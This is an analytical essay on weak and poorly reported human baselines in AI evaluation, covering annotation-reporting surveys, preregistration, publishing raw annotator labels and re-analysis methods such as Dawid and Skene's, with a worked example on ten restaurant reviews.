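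Two larger reviews looked at annotation in language research. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers from major computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long machine-written texts. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) covers 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 298 of which used human annotators. The table gives the share of papers that mention each detail.

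| Detail | Mei and colleagues, 284 papers | Klie and colleagues, 298 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 77% | – |
| Recruitment platform | 35% | – |
| Requirements for taking part | 14% | 26% |
| Training | – | 18% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality, including training | 22% | – |
| Guidelines | 52% | 60% |
| Pay | 29% | – |
| Filtering labels afterwards | 6% | 15% |
| Removing poor annotators | – | 13% |

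The two columns don't match exactly. Klie and colleagues, for example, counted a paper under guidelines if it described the labels or showed the annotation screen. But the figures in both columns are low. Only 29 percent of the papers in the first column mention pay, so at most 29 percent reported recruitment, guidelines and pay together.

Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details and expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of them. The median paper reported 7, and only five papers reported more than 13. Mei and colleagues counted any mention of a detail, however vague. Half of the papers that described their annotators called them domain experts, and Mei and colleagues accepted that description without checking it.

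Some of the unreported steps surely took place, and Klie and colleagues assume that many more projects trained their annotators than said so. But when a paper doesn't mention training, readers can't tell whether the annotators had three weeks of it or none. Klie and colleagues also graded each project's overall quality management and rated about 30 percent subpar, often because the paper described the process briefly or not at all. One person did all the grading, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. They suspect that the field as a whole does worse, because their sample favours popular datasets from leading conferences.

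Mei and colleagues found that reporting rates stayed about the same from 2023 to 2025. Over that period, researchers increasingly used human judgments to check whether a language model could do the judging. Claims that models can replace or outperform annotators usually come from studies of this kind, and Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among those they read in full.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM criteria to three model reports from spring 2025. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped write the standard. They chose companies that already reported more than most, and they gave each company a chance to object to their findings. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's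 report on Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out before the standard did, so they can't show whether it has changed anything.

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so Reed and colleagues looked up experts' scores in other publications and added them to the chart. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one of the six, a virology test, the experts took a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59 percent on the easier version and 44 percent on the harder one. The questions also differed slightly, but the experts' score could easily be ten points too low for a fair comparison. Reed and colleagues disclose the mismatch in the note under the chart, but not in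 the sentence about outperforming experts.

### Whether disclosure deters misuse

Calderon and colleagues want readers and reviewers to assess the choice of annotators critically. Such scrutiny will deter a researcher from using a weak baseline only if she expects a reviewer to find the description of the annotators, notice that they don't fit the claim, and insist on a change.

A fifth of the papers that Mei and colleagues read gave the details of their human evaluation only in an appendix. In several cases, Klie and colleagues followed a reference to an appendix or supplement and couldn't find the promised material there or online.

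Many conferences have introduced checklists, but according to Mei and colleagues, authors fill them in without outside validation and reviewers rarely audit the answers. Even well-meaning authors and reviewers can miss errors. Mei and colleagues offer a paragraph about their own study as a model of concise reporting, but it gives their coders' agreement on yes/no questions as 73 percent, while their methods section gives 81 percent. The two passages also report different kappas. The error hardly affects their findings, and a reader can catch it by comparing the passages, but readers usually have nothing to check a paper's description of its annotators against.

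Checking whether a paper reports these details can be quick. Klie and colleagues spent a little over 100 hours on their 591 papers, about ten minutes per paper, or twenty counting only the papers with human annotation or validation. Automating the check was less successful. When Mei and colleagues had a GPT-4o model look for the same details, it matched the human coders 78 percent of the time on pay but only 50 percent on whether a paper included its guidelines, no better than chance. Newer models would probably do better. Deciding whether the annotators suit the claim is harder, because a reviewer has to know who would be a good annotator for that task.

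A paper can also describe poor annotators accurately and still mislead. Törnberg discloses that his two experts did not specialise in American politics, but more people will read the word "experts" in his title than will read that disclosure. McCaslin and colleagues concede that a company can meet their own standard in full while reporting badly flawed tests and drawing the wrong conclusions about risk. They designed the standard to give outsiders the information needed to spot the flaws.

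An easy improvement would be to describe the annotators in the claim itself. Readers would not misunderstand "The model outperforms three untrained students," even without further disclosure. This wording could also discourage weak baselines, since few researchers would hire untrained students to make such a claim. Neither the list by Calderon and colleagues nor STREAM's baseline criteria include this recommendation.

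The disclosures can be brief, although the usual objection to longer checklists is that they take space and time. Mei and colleagues' sample paragraph covers most of the essentials in about 150 words, though they accept that fast-moving teams may reasonably put speed first. McCaslin and colleagues similarly found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. McCaslin and colleagues also allow companies to withhold dangerous details if an outside body, such as a government AI security institute, confirms in the report that it has seen them. Human baselines should seldom need that exception, because the number of annotators and their hourly pay are not dangerous to disclose.

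Mandatory questions also make it harder to hide unfavorable results, even if reviewers are lazy. A researcher who discarded a pilot in which people did well can leave it out when nobody asks. If a form asks how many groups she tested, she has to reveal the pilot or write something false. A false answer would give an investigator a specific claim to check against payment records and emails.

### Fixing the annotators in advance

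Preregistration would make it harder to choose annotators by their results. Before collecting labels, the researcher would register where she will recruit, whom she will accept, how many she will hire, what training, pay and time they will get, and when she will exclude someone. She would also register her pilots and the group she intends to name in her claim.

This would prevent some kinds of misuse but not others. Suppose untrained students would average 80 on the restaurant reviews and trained ones 93. If the researcher runs two pilots with untrained students and keeps the worse one, her baseline will average about 77.7, assuming the same spread between pilots as before. Registering the first group in advance brings the expected baseline back to 80. It doesn't close the 13-point gap between untrained and trained students, because she can register a plan to use untrained students and follow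 it. The plan would at least be public before the result, so a critic could object to the choice of students without seeming to object to the result.

Some researchers have registered parts of such a plan. Schroeder and colleagues preregistered their experiment on annotators who see a model's suggestions, and Ventirozos and colleagues preregistered a rule for flagging poor annotators. Because that rule was on record, readers can see that Ventirozos and colleagues departed from it when they removed two annotators, and can judge the reasons.

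STREAM asks companies to report what results would have changed their conclusions, and whether they registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. In one sample passage, a company registers that a score below 60 percent, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skills. This stops the company from moving the threshold after the test, but it doesn't make the threshold reliable if the undergraduates' average was poorly measured. None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues examined stated concretely what would have overturned its conclusions.

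Having someone else recruit the annotators deals with the 13 points more directly, since the person who wants the model to win no longer chooses the people it is compared with. This already happens when a benchmark's creators test people and AI companies later compare their models with the published scores. For instance, the SecureBio team that developed the virology test also measured the experts' scores on it. Benchmark creators often have an incentive to report high human scores, because these show that a benchmark is solvable and leave room for models to improve. Of the 47 human accuracies that Kang and colleagues found in benchmark papers, 40 were above 70 percent.

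An independent baseline can still be weak. Kang and colleagues had no stake in V\*, but their human baseline of 60.6 percent is far below the published one, probably because of the small images. It would be a poor baseline for a claim about people who can zoom in. Independent recruiters also need to know what the claim will be. An agency asked for "100 human annotators" will reasonably send crowd workers, even if the paper's claim is about dermatologists.

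Esposito and Zhang want benchmarks in general to be governed independently, with secret test questions and transparent procedures. They would keep the questions secret because published questions can leak into training data and make the test less valid, but they would publish the procedures because doing so makes it more valid. A description of the annotators belongs with the procedures. Their argument is economic and doesn't show that independently run human baselines are better in practice.

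Disclosure also lets outsiders check a published human score. Kang and colleagues came within two points of the published human score on Winoground, a test of matching captions to images. On MMVP, another image benchmark, the published score was 95.7 percent and their best score was 82.5, although the original scoring was stricter. Their sample of questions, the participants, the screens or the time people took may explain part of the gap. Without a record of the original conditions, nobody can find out by rerunning the test in the same way.

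## What published raw annotations let others check

Rerunning a human baseline takes new annotators and more money, but anyone with a study's raw annotations (every label each annotator gave each item) can redo its calculations in an afternoon. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish them, but according to *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of polarized annotations, researchers often release only one combined label per item. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) covers 28 hate-speech datasets, of which 16 were publicly accessible and 13 came with agreement figures. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 2,667 annotation tasks, also found that papers often leave out agreement values, which readers could calculate themselves if they had the raw labels.

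### What a useful release contains

In a useful release, each row holds one annotator's label for one item. Part of the file for the restaurant reviews might look like this:

| Review | Annotator | Label | Seconds spent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | no | 21 | kept |
| 4 | D | yes | 2 | kept |
| 4 | E | no | 19 | excluded: failed the practice test |

The letters hide the annotators' names but stay the same throughout the file, so a reader can collect all of annotator D's work. Even a few careless annotators can affect the results. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) showed that if 10 percent of the votes on a public chatbot leaderboard are of poor quality, models can move by up to five places.

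The published file should include excluded rows, because omitting them can make the annotators look more consistent, or less capable, than they were. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found nine datasets whose creators had thrown away the items that annotators disagreed on. The release should also include the guidelines as the annotators saw them, the model's prompt and version, and the model's label for every item.

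*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of detail. The first is the most common. The table shows what a reader can work out at each level if the model's labels are also public.

| What the researchers publish | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|
| The majority vote on each item | How often the model matches the vote |
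| How many annotators chose each label | How often annotators agree with one another and with the model |
| Every label, with an anonymous identifier | How each annotator did, and how the result changes without them |
| The same, plus annotators' backgrounds | Whether some groups are outvoted more than others |

The replacement test by Omar and colleagues needs only the second level, because it treats the labels on an item as an unordered set. This is useful because many existing datasets omit annotators' identities. But the test compares the model with a typical member of the pool, so it can't show that one person is lowering the pool's quality. With group labels, researchers can also run the test separately for each group.

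### Re-analysing ten reviews

Suppose a researcher reports that her model agrees with annotators better than they agree with one another, and publishes these labels:

| Review | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no | yes | no |
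| 6 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 9 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Ten reviews are far too few to establish anything, but the same steps work on a thousand. A critic starts by recomputing agreement. Any two of Ana, Ben and Chloe match on 8 reviews, while Dev matches Ana on 4, Ben on 6 and Chloe on 4, so the six pairs average 63 percent. The model matches each of the four people on 7 reviews, or 70 percent, so the researcher's claim is true.

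Next, the critic scores each annotator against the other three. Ben matches 73 percent of the others' labels, Ana and Chloe 67 percent each, and Dev 47 percent. The model scores 70 percent against any three of them, so it beats everyone except Ben.

Dev answered yes to every review. Without his answers, the other three annotators agree with one another 80 percent of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha for the human annotators rises from 0.26 to 0.61. The model still agrees with those three only 70 percent of the time and now trails all of them.

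The critic needs a reason for dropping Dev besides his low agreement. His unbroken run of yeses is one, and a record of two seconds per review would be another. She should still report the result with and without him.

Finally, she reads the guidelines. Reviews 4 and 8 praise only the dessert, so under the dessert rule both should be labeled yes. She uses the majority vote of Ana, Ben and Chloe as the reference label but changes those two reviews to yes. The model is now right on all ten reviews. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, who may not have read any of the reviews, are each right on seven.

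The model outperforms the annotators again, and by more than the researcher claimed. This counts in the model's favour if the annotators had the rule and ignored it, but the baseline is weak if only the model's prompt contained the rule. The critic needs to see both sets of instructions to tell which happened.

### Estimating competence without an answer key

The critic had to decide whether to drop Dev. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that instead estimates how reliable each annotator is. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each annotator's probability of giving a particular label depends only on the true label. For a yes/no question, each annotator has two error rates: how often they say no when the answer is yes, and yes when it is no.

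The calculation goes round in a loop:

1. Start with the majority vote as a provisional answer, counting a tie as half yes and half no.
2. Estimate every annotator's error rates against the provisional answers, and the overall share of yeses.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is a yes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

On the ten reviews, Ana and Chloe each have an estimated error rate of 25 percent on true yeses and zero on true noes. Ben has zero on yeses and one in seven on noes. Dev has zero on yeses and 100 percent on noes. The estimated share of yeses is 0.533.

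Review 10 was a tie, with Ana and Chloe saying no and Ben and Dev saying yes. To settle it, the method compares how likely those four labels are under each answer, taking the annotators in the order of the table:

if yes: 0.533 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.033

if no: 0.467 × 1 × 0.143 × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.067

The second figure is twice the first, so the correct label for the review is "no" with probability two thirds. Dev's label makes no difference because he always says "yes", so the method in effect removes him without anyone having to justify it.

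The method fails on reviews 4 and 8, however. Ana, Ben and Chloe all said no to both, so it treats no as the certain label and counts the language model as wrong. It assumes that annotators make mistakes independently given the true label, but their mistakes aren't independent if they have all missed the same rule. The method would also rate annotators as highly accurate if they had all copied one model's suggestions.

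Adding several language models to the panel is risky for the same reason. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with one another more than people did, and suggested that this may reflect a shared bias. A competence model that treats them as independent annotators could favor their labels and give the people lower competence scores.

Many datasets also contain too few labels per person. *QuMAB* (2025) reports an average of about 200 for CIFAR-10H, the photograph dataset, and about 42 for LabelMe, another image collection. With CIFAR-10H's ten categories, Dawid and Skene's method has to estimate 90 probabilities for each annotator, which leaves about two labels per probability. With 42 labels, even a single accuracy figure is imprecise. If an annotator got 80 percent of them right, the 95 percent margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

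### What re-analyses have found

GoEmotions is a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments that annotators tagged with 28 emotion categories. Its creators released the raw labels, and the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski used them in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* to compare individual annotators with the consensus. One comment reads, "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five people gave it five different answers, ranging from "gratitude" to "excitement and joy". The consensus kept any emotion that at least two people had chosen, which left only "approval", although three of the five hadn't chosen it.

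Kucharski held out the annotators one at a time and found that most matched the consensus poorly. BERT, a language model that the dataset's creators had trained on the consensus labels, had an F1 score of only 0.46, but that was better than 87 percent of the annotators. Kucharski argues that the model had at best learned the rule for combining labels, while each annotator reported what he or she saw in a comment, so its higher score need not mean that it was superhuman at recognizing emotion. He also notes that the model did poorly on other emotion datasets until the researchers trained it further on labels from those datasets.

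Prabhakaran and colleagues had already examined the same labels one emotion at a time. For "disgust", 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority vote. Some may have been careless, but low agreement among so many could also mean that the vote poorly summarizes how readers see disgust. In a separate dataset on sentiment, Black annotators agreed with the majority slightly less than white annotators (average kappa 0.37 versus 0.42). The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group.

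Raw labels also let a critic replace the majority vote with the full split of opinion. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) did this for medical images in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, counting a finding reported by 6 of 10 experts as 0.6 rather than as a plain yes. Among ten models for detecting an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, the one ranked first on a standard measure fell to sixth, and the one ranked fourth rose to first. Only 0.004 had separated those two models originally, so the old ranking meant little. More stable rankings are a better argument for using split labels. When Lionetti and colleagues repeatedly redrew the annotations at random, split labels gave significantly steadier rankings on eight of nine tasks with one of their two measures, and on three with the other.

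In the most thorough re-analysis, *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) studied ratings of mathematics teaching in American primary schools. Sixty-three raters had watched videos of lessons and scored them on 13 aspects of teaching. They would be hard to dismiss as a weak baseline, since the original project had recruited them for their mathematical background, made them pass a certification exam and held regular meetings to keep their scoring consistent. The public data, which also include ratings on a second scale, contain more than 400,000 human scores.

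Hardy compared the raters with two families of models that worked from lesson transcripts. He had trained the first, called encoders, on the human ratings. The second, GPT models from a 2023 study, had received only prompts and had rated four of the 13 aspects.

| Who rated the lessons | Rank correlation with a human rater | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|
| Certified raters | 0.19 to 0.47 | 0.114 |
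| Encoders | 0.33 to 0.57 | 0.106 |
| GPT models | 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.007 |

The encoders had a higher correlation than the human raters on all 13 aspects, which by the usual standard makes them superhuman. Generalizability measures how well the ratings would keep teachers in the same order if the lesson or the rater changed. By this measure, the encoders were slightly worse than people overall, and much worse on some aspects. For the quality of a teacher's explanations, the encoders' correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for people, but their generalizability was zero, compared with 0.15. Hardy suspects that the encoders had picked up on ways of speaking that go with high scores but have little to do with explaining things well.

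Hardy also fitted a model, related to Dawid and Skene's, that estimates how harsh and consistent each rater is, and then whether raters are harsher on Black teachers than on white ones. Both people and models showed racial biases, which correlations alone would not have revealed. On the aspect where the correlations were lowest, every encoder was biased against Black teachers. Fewer than 1 percent of the training labels for that aspect had the top score, so the encoders may have learned from a few unrepresentative lessons. Hardy warns that the encoders would also learn any bias that the raters shared on average.

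Hardy could do this work because other people had published the human ratings, the transcripts and the GPT models' ratings. Another team had reported only its best models' correlations, not the underlying ratings, so he could include those correlations in his first chart but could not test the models for generalizability or bias.

### What the file cannot show

Re-analyzing the annotations can't reveal that better annotators were available. Dev's labels suggest that he wasn't trying. But if all four people had worked carefully and known too little, their file could look much like one from experts on a difficult task.

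A dropped pilot leaves no trace either, because the labels from the group that the researcher kept look complete on their own.

She could also have invented the labels. A few lines of code based on the noise model can produce simulated annotators with any kappa she likes, and a little more work can add plausible working times. Careless forgers may leave patterns, such as errors spread too evenly across easy and hard items, but a file without them could still be fake. Payment records and messages to annotators are better evidence that real people did the work.

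Human annotators may have asked a chatbot for the answers. A critic can run several models on the items and check whether the annotators repeat one model's unusual mistakes. If they do, it is reasonable to suspect copying, especially if they took three seconds over long texts. But people and models sometimes misread a text in the same way, so shared mistakes alone don't prove copying.

### Privacy, leaked test items and controlled access

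Researchers have good reasons to withhold some data. An annotator's labels on political or offensive texts can reveal much about her opinions, and removing her name may not hide her identity. In the sentiment data that Prabhakaran and colleagues used, two annotators had described themselves as Middle Eastern and one as non-binary. Anyone who knew that a non-binary acquaintance had taken part could have found all of that person's labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish annotators' backgrounds only where they can do so responsibly. Merging small groups makes individuals harder to identify. Most of the checks on the ten reviews don't require backgrounds.

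Lionetti and colleagues think the risk is usually low in medicine, where annotators tend to be professionals who have given informed consent. They recommend random identifiers, imprecise timestamps, a data-protection assessment and a release agreement that forbids misuse. Imprecise timestamps would make it harder to catch annotators who rushed, but researchers can publish how many seconds each item took without the date or time of day.

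Sometimes the texts are more sensitive than the labels. *They Are Not the Same* (2026), a study of emotions in conversation, limits its release to labels, item identifiers and technical details, which others can match to an existing dataset. This works well if outsiders can get the original texts elsewhere. Without the texts, they can recompute agreement but can't judge whether a disputed label was reasonable.

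Public test items can also end up in the training data of later models. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened with two of their ten datasets, SummEval and MT-Bench. Published labels make the problem worse, because a model that has seen them can reproduce the majority vote without doing the task. Leakage spoils future comparisons, but a critic can still check an old one using the model labels already in the file. Researchers who want to reuse a test can publish the labels for half the items and keep the rest secret.

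Controlled access is a compromise. One of the ten datasets, LGBTeen, is available only on request. It contains experts' assessments of the emotional support that language models gave to queer youth. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) made its reference annotations freely available, but anyone who wants the labels from its professional annotators and crowd workers must ask one of its authors. The weakness is that critics must ask the person they may criticise, who can refuse or not reply. An independent archive with published rules for access would be better.

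Researchers who can't share individual labels can still publish how often each pair of annotators agreed and how often the model agreed with each annotator. With four annotators, the ten-review example needs ten numbers. A reader could use them to find that Dev agreed least with the others and that the model's lead disappears without him, but not that the other three had missed the dessert rule.
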